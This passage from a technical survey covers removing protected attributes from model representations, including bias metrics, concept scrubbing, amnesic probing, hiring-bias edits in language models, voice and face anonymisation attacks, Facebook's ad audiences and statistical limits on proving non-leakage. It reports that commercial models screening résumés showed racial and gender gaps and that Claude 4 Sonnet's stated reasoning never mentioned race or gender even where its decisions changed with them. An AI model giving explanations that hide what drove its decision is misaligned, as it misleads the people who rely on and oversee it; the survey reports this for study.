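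Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts unequal performance. They made word vectors more or less biased, either by changing the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then used these vectors to train hundreds of models for either coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) or detecting hate speech in English or Spanish. For each task, they measured gaps in precision and recall between groups.

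No correlation held across all conditions. The paper shows scatterplots rather than printing coefficients, and describes these patterns:

| Task | Relation between WEAT and performance gaps |
|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderately positive with word2vec vectors, none with fastText |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall; for recall, positive after moving vectors and negative after changing the text |
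| Spanish hate speech, gender | Never positive; moderately negative for precision with fastText |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Positive only for recall with fastText after changing the text; negative for precision with word2vec |

The two measures matched most closely for coreference, since both used common occupations. The choice of word-vector algorithm also mattered. Before any change to the vectors, fastText gave precision on English hate speech that was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower for tweets aimed at men.

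Intrinsic and extrinsic bias metrics may fail to correlate because they measure different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) therefore aligns the biases before comparing the metrics. It justifies the comparison by arguing that the harm behind an intrinsic score is unclear, whereas a hate-speech detector that wrongly censors African-American English clearly harms the people who use it.

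Probes may be a better internal measure than WEAT. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained the language model RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, using either the original data or a version altered to reduce bias. They then measured how easily a probe could learn gender from the vectors, using a score called the compression rate, which is higher when gender is easier to extract. Finally, they froze the language model and retrained only its last layer, the occupation classifier, on the original data.

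The last two columns give the correlation between an occupation's gap in true positive rates and its share of women.

| Training data | Compression rate | Correlation, as trained | Correlation, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Scrubbed of names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Balanced by discarding biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

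Discarding biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women gave the fairest decisions, but gender was still about as easy to extract from the vectors as before. Retraining one layer brought most of the bias back. Balancing the data by repeating biographies instead made gender much easier to extract.

In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a linear classifier on its vectors, using the balanced data. The correlation was just 0.15. The vectors were unchanged and still contained gender, so the improvement came entirely from how the classifier used them.

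They also computed R², the share of variation in output bias that a linear fit on the compression rate explains. For occupation prediction, R² for the total gap in true positive rates was 0.05, and 0.45 after they retrained the last layer. For coreference, R² for the difference in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 0.82, and 0.71 after retraining. When they replaced the compression rate with CEAT, a version of WEAT for word vectors that depend on the surrounding text, R² was at most 0.08 for occupation prediction and 0.36 for coreference. Each analysis compared only four ways of preparing the training data, repeated with different random seeds, so a few unusual methods could produce a high R².

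Ravfogel and colleagues cite seven studies from 2021 to 2023, including these two, and describe the link between internal and output bias as relatively weak or inconsistent. The retraining results suggest that this is partly because the next classifier can use extractable gender information, but whether it does depends on its training data.

### How a model recomputes a removed attribute

Erasing an attribute inside a language model is harder than erasing it from one final vector. The model keeps a separate vector for every word position and updates these vectors at each layer, partly by copying information between positions. In the sentence "The nurse said she was tired", if an eraser removes gender from the vector for "nurse" at layer 5, the vector for "she" still contains gender, and layer 6 can copy it to other positions. Even if the eraser is applied to every position at layer 5, layer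 6 may turn a nonlinear trace of gender into a linear one, as multiplying the two coordinates does in the four-cluster example.

Concept scrubbing, from *LEACE*, therefore applies a linear eraser to the input of every layer. Fitting all the erasers to the original model in advance may fail, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. Instead, the procedure works through the model in order:

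1. Compute the vectors entering the first layer and fit LEACE to them.
2. Apply the eraser and run the layer on the cleaned vectors.
3. Fit a new eraser to the input of the next layer, and continue to the end.

The researchers tested this by removing part of speech, such as noun or verb, and measuring how well the models predicted text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, so lower is better. SAL is an earlier linear eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The "random" column gives the loss after deleting the same number of random directions, and the last column gives the loss of a model that predicts only from the frequencies of tokens (words or word pieces).

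| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random deletion did almost no harm, so the models depend heavily on the directions that LEACE removed. But after LEACE, three of the four Pythia models in the full results did worse than the token-frequency baseline, which ignores context completely, so missing information about part of speech cannot explain their performance. The later layers probably handled the unfamiliar vectors badly.

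Scrubbing also leaves nonlinear traces at each layer, and a model may use them. A reader's comment on a post by d_model, a group that trains AI agents to study the inside of models, describes a possible case. The reader deleted the difference between the averages of structural classes in a protein model. When the reader also removed differences in the classes' shapes, the likelihood of the correct amino acids fell by 2%. This is weak evidence because the comment reports no control for general damage. *LEACE* calls for tests on narrower concepts than part of speech, with measures of behaviour that show whether scrubbing has the expected effect.

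### Inferring use from what breaks

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test what information a model uses. If BERT predicts words less accurately after an eraser removes part-of-speech information from its representations, then BERT was presumably relying on that information. They found no correlation between how well a probe can read a property and how much removing that property affects the model's predictions.

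The eraser may also have damaged information other than the property, which could itself change the model's decisions. Elazar and colleagues used INLP, which deletes many directions, and Kumar and colleagues later showed that its probes can pick up features of the task. Amnesic probing includes two controls for this damage. One deletes the same number of random directions, which should do less harm than deleting the property. The other gives the true values of the property back to the model, which should restore its accuracy.

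*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with three erasers. Mean projection deletes one direction for each class, based on the difference between that class's average vector and the average vector of the other classes. The unedited model predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The table shows accuracy (%) after each edit.

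| Edit | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties. It used 779 projections for grammatical relations and 765 for detailed parts of speech, while BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates. Deleting that many random directions leaves almost nothing of the vector, so the control could hardly have shown a difference between INLP and random removal. In the original study, which used fewer projections, accuracy for detailed parts of speech was 12.3% with INLP and 56.5% with random directions.

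Mean projection and LEACE passed the control for all three properties. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the true labels back, accuracy was 96.6% to 96.8% with these two methods and 87.1% to 96.6% with INLP. The higher figures exceed the unedited model's accuracy, so the labels may supply more information than the eraser removed.

The choice of eraser can also change which layer seems to matter most for a property. *LEACE* tested removing part of speech from BERT one layer at a time. Removal with INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while removal with the LEACE eraser had little effect until layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. INLP reduced the dimension of the vectors by 360 and LEACE by 17. Linear probes, by contrast, predicted part of speech best from earlier layers.

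A small effect is also hard to interpret. It may mean that the model does not use the property, or that it recovers the property from other positions or from a nonlinear trace left after removal.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied these ideas to hiring. They gave language models 111 real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview each applicant. Copies of a résumé differed only in names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant. They measured the difference in interview rates between paired groups, averaged over four instructions not to discriminate.

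With a simple prompt, these instructions kept racial gaps below about 2 percentage points in the four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

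Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender. This was true even of Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's apparent identity.

The researchers then edited the open models' internal vectors. For race and for gender, they computed the difference between the two groups' average vectors at each layer, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a unit vector u. The edit, which they applied at every layer and word position, is

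v′ = v − (u·v − b)u, for each attribute

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Every vector therefore gets the same neutral value along that direction (exactly so when there is a single attribute). The directions came from artificial decision scenarios that another team had written, not from the résumés. Even so, the gaps in the realistic settings fell to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all.

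In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and indicated race indirectly, by adding membership of a college's alumni technology network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, indicated Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory indicated White ones. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Across this test and another with a highly selective employer, the gaps reached 7.6 points before the edit and were mostly below 2.5 points after it. The edit used a race direction learned from unrelated scenarios, so the smaller gaps suggest that the models were responding at least partly to race, and not only to differences in the colleges' prestige and focus.

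The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 0.5 points for Mistral and Gemma-2, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the Gemma-3 models. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points with the simple prompt, but with the realistic prompt, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0% and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting bias. But closing a 12-point gap between two equal groups by raising the lower rate would increase the average by only 6 points, so the edit probably affected Gemma-3 12B's decisions in other ways too. The random-direction control from amnesic probing would help separate these effects.

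These results support the claim that the edit reduced race and gender gaps on the tested prompts, but they do not show that race or gender is absent from the vectors. The published formula doesn't even guarantee that a linear probe can't detect them. Suppose two groups' averages differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, which have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The edit removes the difference along u = (0.89, 0.45), but the averages still differ by −0.2 in the first coordinate and 0.4 in the second. The theorem behind LEACE implies that a linear probe could still detect the attribute from this remaining difference. Karvonen and Marks do not claim to erase every trace of the attribute, since they aimed only to neutralise its influence on decisions.

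The error bars on the measured gaps are probably too narrow, because they treat the four instructions as independent samples even though all four were tested on the same résumés. The study covered one occupational field and two racial groups, and its prompts typically lacked a detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan (2025), which removed a set of race-related directions from two smaller language models, cut bias by about half but transferred poorly to differently worded prompts. Karvonen and Marks' own edit transferred much better, but the instructions against discrimination had also worked until the researchers added a company description. An employer would therefore need to repeat the paired-résumé test with its own prompts, and again whenever it changed the model.

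## Outside tests of voice, face and advertising systems

The makers of an eraser usually choose the attackers that test it, and they can keep adjusting the eraser until those attackers fail. Outside testers start after the eraser is finished and have every reason to find a leak. Researchers have published such tests of voice-disguising software, face-recognition vectors meant to hide gender, and a Facebook advertising tool that does not use age or gender.

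### What voice anonymisation removes and keeps

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, held in 2020, 2022 and 2024, is a contest in which research teams build software to hide who is speaking. The attribute to remove, speaker identity, has as many values as there are speakers. Under the 2024 rules, described in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the software had to make each recording sound like someone else while keeping the words and the speaker's emotion. A speech recogniser and an emotion classifier, both trained on ordinary speech, measured how much of each survived.

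The attacker has some recordings of a known person and one anonymised recording of an unknown speaker. A speaker-verification network turns the recordings into vectors and scores their similarity, and the attacker declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold wrongly accepts fewer strangers but wrongly rejects more true matches. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal. Guessing gives 50%, so a higher EER means better protection. If the scores for true matches and for strangers are normally distributed with equal variance, EERs of 4.6%, 25% and 40% correspond to AUROCs of 0.99, 0.83 and 0.64.

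The equal error rate (EER) on the unprotected test recordings was 4.6%. At an EER of 25%, an attacker could narrow a search for a speaker but not identify them. If the attacker compared one anonymised recording with recordings of 1,000 strangers, they would wrongly accept about 250 of the strangers, and they would accept the true speaker three times out of four.

### From ignorant to informed attackers

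The 2020 contest used three kinds of attacker, which differ in how much they adapt to the protection.

| Attacker | Recordings of the known person | Training data for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Original | Original speech |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymised by the attacker | Original speech |
| Semi-informed | Anonymised by the attacker | Speech anonymised by the attacker |

If an anonymiser shuffled the coordinates of every voice vector in the same way, an ignorant attacker would compare shuffled vectors with unshuffled ones and learn nothing. A lazy-informed attacker would apply the same shuffle to the unshuffled vectors, which would restore every similarity score exactly. If the anonymiser also added heavy noise to most coordinates, the noise would swamp the lazy-informed attacker's scores, but a semi-informed attacker could learn from examples which coordinates were still reliable.

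The 2022 and 2024 contests ranked systems only against semi-informed attackers. In 2024, the attacker ran the anonymiser on 104,014 public recordings by 921 speakers and trained a network on the results. The attacker needs no recordings from the people under attack except the few to be matched. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) keeps the ignorant and semi-informed attackers but gives both the speaker's neighbourhood and household size, which the contests leave out.

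An ignorant attacker's failure is therefore weak evidence of protection, and a badly trained informed attacker's failure is only slightly better evidence. *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (2025) searched the literature for exaggerated results and found one that overstated performance by 74% in relative terms.

### What the contest's best attacks recovered

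Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems in 2024. Against the standard attacker, 28 systems reached an EER of at least 10%, 15 reached 30%, and six reached 40%. The highest EER, 49.5%, came from a system that transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read the text. This process loses almost everything except the words, and the emotion classifier's average accuracy over four emotions fell from 71% to 30.6%, when guessing would give 25%.

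These tests were only partly independent. The organisers fixed the attacker's design and retrained it themselves, but each team supplied the anonymised speech for that training. Two of the six highest-scoring systems broke the contest's rules. One of the teams had anonymised the training speech differently from the test speech, which can weaken the attacker and make the protection look better than it is.

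The organisers then ran a second contest, this time for attackers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on three of the organisers' own baselines and four entries from the earlier contest that had scored above 40%. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) allowed a system's makers to attack it as official competitors only if they released its code, so that rivals had the same access.

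Eleven teams submitted attacks. The best attack on each system lowered its EER by 7 to 18 points, a relative drop of 25% to 44%. One team had the best attack on six of the seven systems, using a fairly simple method. It took a network that already recognised speakers well and adapted it to the anonymised speech, whereas the standard attacker was trained only on anonymised speech. Both attackers were semi-informed, so attackers with that label can differ in how well they use what they know.

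The organisers' selection of the four entries for their high scores is unlikely to explain most of the drop in EER. High scores tend to fall on any retest, but all seven systems, including the baselines, lost at least a quarter of their EER. According to the contest's report, the best systems still had EERs above 25% after the attacks, which it calls moderate protection. The later report on the 2024 challenge gives inconsistent figures, with all the systems at 20% or more in its results but the four entries below 20% in its conclusion.

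An average EER can also hide poor protection for some people. For each recording, one of the four entries randomly used either the synthetic voice or a voice-conversion method that typically had an EER of no more than 10% when used alone. Its EER of 41.3% averages over well-protected and poorly protected recordings. Another 2024 system had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men.

### Rhythm and pitch as proxies

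Anonymisers mostly replace a voice's timbre, but people also differ in rhythm, pitch and accent. Tomashenko and colleagues cite several studies in which attackers identified speakers from such features after anonymisation. These features are proxies for identity, and some also carry emotion, which the contest requires anonymisers to keep.

*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, reports tests of baseline systems in French, Spanish, English and German for the fourth contest, which began in March 2026. It allows a direct comparison of two systems that transcribe speech and synthesise it again in a new voice. One uses altered versions of the original pitch, loudness and timing, while the other estimates these features from the text. The table gives averages over the four languages.

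| System | EER (%) | Word errors (%) | Emotion accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.7 | 78.9 |
| Synthesis with the speaker's altered pitch and timing | 11.8 | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| Synthesis with pitch and timing estimated from text | 40.5 | 22.0 | 24.8 |

Dropping the speaker's own pitch and timing more than tripled the EER. Emotion accuracy was already near chance in the system that kept pitch and timing, so in this case most of the identity information they carried was of no use to the listener.

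The system's 40.5% average combines a score of 22.7% in English with scores between 45% and 48% in the other three languages. The attacker had been trained on English recordings to handle converted voices, so it may have been weaker in the other languages. If so, a custodian would be wrong to read the French result as near-perfect anonymity, because the score would partly reflect the attacker's weakness.

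The 2026 attacker is stronger than its predecessor. Before adapting to a particular anonymiser, it trains on about 9,000 hours of speech converted by other software. One baseline scored 34% in 2024 and 21.3% against the new attacker. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the attacker in the 2026 test must also distinguish men from women, which is easier if the anonymiser leaves traces of gender. Another baseline, which only shifts resonances in the voice, gave almost no protection, scoring 4.7% compared with 3.9% for unprotected speech.

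The contests measured these EERs on recordings of people reading audiobooks. The main English test set had 29 known speakers, and the English part of the multilingual set had 42. Noisy phone calls could be harder to attack, while spontaneous speech could give an attacker more speaking habits to recognise.

### Face templates that are meant to hide gender

A face-recognition system stores each face as a vector, called a template, and treats two templates as belonging to the same person if they are similar enough. Templates also reveal gender, and several research groups have altered templates to hide gender while keeping them usable for matching. Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) attacked two of these methods in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*.

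PFRNet is an autoencoder that learns to separate gender from the rest of a face template. PE-MIU cuts the template into blocks and shuffles them at random, and its matching software can still compare shuffled templates. The shuffling disrupts an ordinary classifier, which relies on each coordinate meaning the same thing in every template.

The attack relies on the matching software instead. Face-recognition systems usually rate two strangers of the same gender as more alike than a man and a woman, and a protection that preserves matching has to preserve most of these similarities. An attacker who can run the protection on photographs of people whose gender is known can therefore guess the gender behind a protected template by finding which of those people it most resembles.

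The table compares the gender-prediction accuracy the makers reported with the accuracy of this attack. The attacker compared the average similarity of the ten closest men with that of the ten closest women, always using photographs from a different collection. Where the table gives a range, Osorio-Roig and colleagues tried two such collections.

| Method and target photographs | Unprotected, makers (%) | Protected, makers (%) | Protected, attack (%) |
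|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet, CelebA | 98.2 | 56.5 | 81.4 |
| PFRNet, Adience | 85.5 | 49.8 | 72.4–83.6 |
| PFRNet, LFW | 95.1 | 58.6 | 80.0 |
| PE-MIU, LFW | 89.5 | 50.2 | 89.0–93.9 |
| PE-MIU, Adience | 89.8 | 44.7 | 87.8–90.4 |
| PE-MIU, ColorFeret | 97.6 | 51.9 | 83.1–87.0 |

On two datasets, the attack predicted gender from PE-MIU's protected templates about as accurately as the developers' classifier had predicted it from unprotected ones. The attack and the developers' tests used somewhat different selections of photographs, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

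Osorio-Roig and colleagues also ran a simpler test, training ordinary classifiers, without tuning them, to predict gender from the protected templates. PFRNet failed this test, since a Gaussian-kernel SVM trained on CelebA reached 86.0% on Adience. That is higher than the similarity attack's result on the same two collections, and far above the 49.8% originally reported for PFRNet on Adience. The paper nevertheless concludes that machine-learning classifiers cannot reliably predict gender from protected templates. That conclusion fits PE-MIU better, since no ordinary classifier exceeded 71% on its templates.

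The similarity attack is a form of nearest-neighbour classification, the same simple method that recovered the most information about race from Simai and colleagues' cleaned tweets. In the face experiments, its advantage over ordinary classifiers came from using PE-MIU's own software to measure similarity. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and lacks only a secret key. This attack requires less knowledge, because the attacker only has to run the software. A company that has licensed the system could do that, but a thief who had only a stolen database could not.

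Osorio-Roig and colleagues suggest encrypting the templates instead, so that only someone with the private key can obtain similarity scores. Encryption does not remove the gender information, so anyone with the key can still predict gender.

Two of the study's six authors had helped to develop both methods, so this was not an outside team, though a hostile choice of attack is also unlikely. The researchers tested one attribute and two methods, which they chose partly because they could obtain the software or the templates. The results may not extend to other body measurements. Commercial iris-recognition systems, for example, do not score strangers of the same gender as more alike than strangers of different genders, so systems must be able to match some kinds of template without preserving this pattern.

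### Facebook's audiences without age or gender

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool also works by similarity. An advertiser uploads a list of people, and the tool finds users who resemble them. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over discrimination in housing advertisements. In a March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed that, for housing, credit and employment advertisements, the tool would stop using age, gender, postcode, relationship status, religious and political views, school, and the sex a user is interested in. Facebook called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

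This change removed inputs from a system without editing any vectors, so it doesn't test an eraser. It is still relevant to proxies, because the remaining inputs can carry a deleted attribute, just as the words in a biography can indicate gender without the pronouns. Facebook said the new tool looked for similarities in online behaviour and activity.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools using only the access an ordinary advertiser has. They took lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, which include gender, age and, in North Carolina, race. They used each tool to create an audience from each list, then showed both audiences the same advertisement for a search engine. Facebook reports the age and gender of the people who see an advertisement.

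When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement through Lookalike Audiences and 91.2% of those who saw it through Special Ad Audiences. When the list contained only men, the shares of men were over 99% and over 95%, respectively. For age, the table gives the percentage of viewers in the same age band as the people on the list.

| Age of people on the list | Lookalike (%) | Special Ad (%) |
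|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| 25–34 | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| 35–44 | 54.8 | 36.1 |
| 45–54 | 49.7 | 32.6 |
| 55–64 | 39.6 | 31.3 |
| 65 and over | 66.4 | 48.5 |

For lists of people aged 35 or over, removing the inputs lowered the share of the audience in the same age band by 8 to 19 percentage points. The new audiences still clearly reflected the age of the people on the list. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe them as almost as biased by age as the old ones, but this is true only for lists of young people.

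Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers estimated it indirectly. They uploaded two more lists of North Carolina voters, one of 900,000 Black voters and one of 900,000 white voters, and used Facebook's estimates of audience size to work out what share of each list an audience contained. A Special Ad audience built from Black voters contained 62.3% of the Black list and 12.3% of the white list, compared with 61.0% and 16.0% for the Lookalike audience. A Special Ad audience built from white voters contained 35.8% of the white list and 10.4% of the Black list, compared with 42.0% and 16.9% for the Lookalike audience.

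In these figures, the ratio between the groups was larger after the change than before, but when the researchers repeated the test with 20 new samples for each race, the new tool's skew was slightly smaller. The researchers call this result suggestive because most people in each audience were on neither list, so their race is unknown. The gender and age figures, by contrast, cover the people who saw the advertisements.

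They also acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, building a Special Ad audience from the email addresses of Facebook employees and using it for a job advertisement. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the advertisement, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers, even though an employer could have chosen the tool to avoid this outcome.

Facebook's software also selects which members of an audience see an advertisement, so equalising the audience would not have been enough either. When the audience was built from random numbers, 72% of the people who saw an advertisement for supermarket jobs were women, while 66% of those who saw one for jobs in artificial intelligence were men.

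Sapiezynski and colleagues note that Facebook had argued in court that advertisers alone are responsible for placing and timing advertisements. The experiment weakens that argument, since the advertiser in it never directly chose the audience's gender or age. But anyone can upload an all-male list on purpose. The test also used deliberately extreme lists, so it doesn't show how skewed typical advertisers' audiences were. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of building the tool incorrectly or of breaking the settlement.

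### From removing inputs to measuring outcomes

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, formerly Facebook, and settled within a week. The department alleged that the algorithm behind Meta's Special Ad Audiences tool discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics when it chose which users could receive housing advertisements. No court ruled on this claim because the parties settled. Meta agreed to stop using the tool for housing advertisements by the end of 2022 and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Engadget's *Meta settles US lawsuit over housing discrimination* reported that Meta also retired the tool for credit and employment advertisements, and that it described discrimination in all three areas as part of a "deep-rooted problem" in the United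 States.

Meta also agreed to build a replacement, the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who see a housing advertisement with everyone who was eligible to see it, and is designed to reduce differences between the two groups by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the system's compliance measures in January 2023, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update With Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023). The department announced that court oversight would continue until 27 June 2026.

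Special Ad Audiences left out the protected attributes, but the Variance Reduction System has to use or estimate them, because measuring a racial gap requires some information about race. The comparison cannot detect a skew in the eligible audience itself. Other terms of the settlement address that problem by ending Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements and barring targeting options related to protected characteristics.

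## What statistical tests, certificates and the law require

A claim that an attribute has been removed covers every classifier that anyone could train on the cleaned vectors. Custodians usually support it with a few probes that scored near chance on a few thousand cases. Statistical methods can provide stronger evidence, but each depends on assumptions or reduces accuracy. Legal requirements mostly concern different questions.

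### What a null result rules out

If a probe classifies 500 of 1,000 balanced test cases correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 46.9% to 53.1%, so its accuracy in the whole population might be 53%. The interval applies only to that probe, trained on that amount of data.

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a leak of a given size. If a probe's true accuracy is 52%, a one-sided test at the 5% level on 1,000 cases will find it significantly above chance only about 35% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,900 cases, or about 15,500 if the true accuracy is 51%. It takes only about 430 if the true accuracy is 56%, like the probe accuracy Elazar and Goldberg found even though their adversary's accuracy was at chance.

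Some tests count leaks instead of measuring accuracy. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), if k independent random trials produce no leak, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. After 256 trials without a leak, the limit is 1.16%. If a tester draws 256 different records at random from a collection of 4,096 and finds no leak, as many as 46 records in the collection could still leak, with the same 95% confidence.

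More test cases don't help with attackers nobody has tried. *TEMPER* (2026), which concerns face-recognition templates, explains why with an identity:

attacker's average log loss = H(Z | X) + attacker's own error

The attacker's loss is the sum of H(Z | X), the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the vector is known, and the attacker's own error, which is never negative. The tester sees only this sum. Guessing a balanced attribute gives a loss of 0.693 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), so a loss of 0.60 proves that the vectors contain at least 0.093 nats of information about it. If the loss is 0.70, the vectors may contain no information about the attribute, or they may reveal it completely to a better attacker.

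### Margins and equivalence tests

An attacker can also beat chance by luck, especially when it has few examples of a rare attribute. He and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the attribute among training cases with the same task label and training attackers on the shuffled data. They took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting AUROCs as the limit for noise, and set the margin above 0.5 to at least 0.02. The margin was 0.023 for CelebA and 0.0785 for the chest X-rays, so an attacker on the X-rays could score 0.578 by luck alone. That estimate is rough because it comes from only 20 shuffles, but the attack after LEACE scored 0.771 within diagnosis groups, well above 0.578.

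A detection margin helps to establish that a leak exists. To claim that there is none, a custodian needs an equivalence test. The custodian states in advance the largest acceptable leak, assumes that the real leak is at least that large, and claims success only if the data reject this assumption. In practice, the upper confidence limit for the leak must fall below the stated maximum.

If the margin is 52% accuracy, a probe that scores exactly 50% on 1,000 cases doesn't allow the custodian to claim that the attribute is gone, because the one-sided 95% upper limit is 52.6%. The same score on 1,700 cases would be enough. A small sample makes this claim harder to support in an equivalence test, whereas it makes an ordinary significance test more likely to find no significant leakage.

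The margin should be based on the harm a leak could do rather than on noise in the data. He and colleagues used their detection margin to check whether TC-LEACE leaked more than LEACE, and they warn that it is not a tolerance for extra leakage. On BiomedCLIP vectors, the main attack's AUROC within diagnosis groups was 0.023 higher after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (95% interval 0.007 to 0.038). This increase is detectable but well within the margin of 0.0785. A hospital with fewer patients would get noisier attack results and, by the same method, a larger margin.

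### Why a sample cannot cap leakage in general

A direct estimate of the mutual information between vectors and attribute, with an upper limit, would remove the need for attackers. The theorem in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) concerns lower limits, so it does not rule this out. Under the theorem, if a method gives a valid lower limit for every distribution, that limit will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, where N is the sample size. With 1,000 cases that is about 19 nats, while a two-valued attribute has at most 0.69, so the theorem places no practical restriction on proving that gender leaks.

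The idea behind their proof does carry over to upper limits, because two very different distributions can produce samples that look the same. Suppose an encoder has a trillion possible outputs, all equally common. In one world, each person's attribute is a fresh coin flip, so the vectors reveal nothing. In another, someone flipped one coin per vector in advance, so the vector determines the attribute. Among 10,000 people, the chance that any two share a vector is about 0.005%. Without a repeat, both worlds produce distinct vectors with random-looking labels. A method whose 95% upper limit is valid for every distribution must give a limit of one full bit in the second world, so it will almost always do the same in the first.

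In *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) prove a general limit on how accurately an auditor can estimate, from n cases, how well the best possible attacker could separate two groups. In the worst case, the average error of any such estimate is at least (1 − 1/I)ⁿ, where I is a version of mutual information between the input and the representation. If an encoder has k equally common outputs, I is k − 1 and the bound is about e^(−n/k), so a reliable estimate needs several times more cases than outputs. For an encoder that gives every input its own vector, there is always some distribution in which the attribute is fully recoverable but no auditor can detect this from the sample.

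This worst case is artificial. In real data, similar vectors often share an attribute, and a classifier can learn from that. But this smoothness is an assumption, and a custodian who relies on it should say so.

### What an independence test can conclude

Simai and colleagues ran a permutation test on their cleaned tweets. It compares the dependence measure HSIC with its values after shuffling the attribute labels, so it doesn't need a trained attacker. Rejecting independence is good evidence of a leak, but it doesn't show how large the leak is or which classifier could use it. The cases must be independent of each other. If the data include many tweets by each author, for example, the tester should shuffle labels between authors, because shuffling them between single tweets can make personal writing habits look like leakage. Shuffling only among cases with the same task label tests for leakage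 conditional on that label.

An HSIC test can refute a claim that an attribute was removed, but a failure to reject independence is much weaker evidence and can't establish the claim. No test has good power against every kind of dependence, as the coin-flip example shows, and HSIC is weak against patterns much finer than its kernel width. The test can also miss a weak dependence when the sample is small, as it did with the samples of 1,000 tweets.

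### Encoders with finitely many outputs

Researchers can put an upper limit on how well any attacker predicts the attribute if the encoder has so few outputs that each occurs many times in the sample. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree to sort people into k cells and gives everyone in a cell the same vector, so any model an attacker trains can learn only which cell a person is in.

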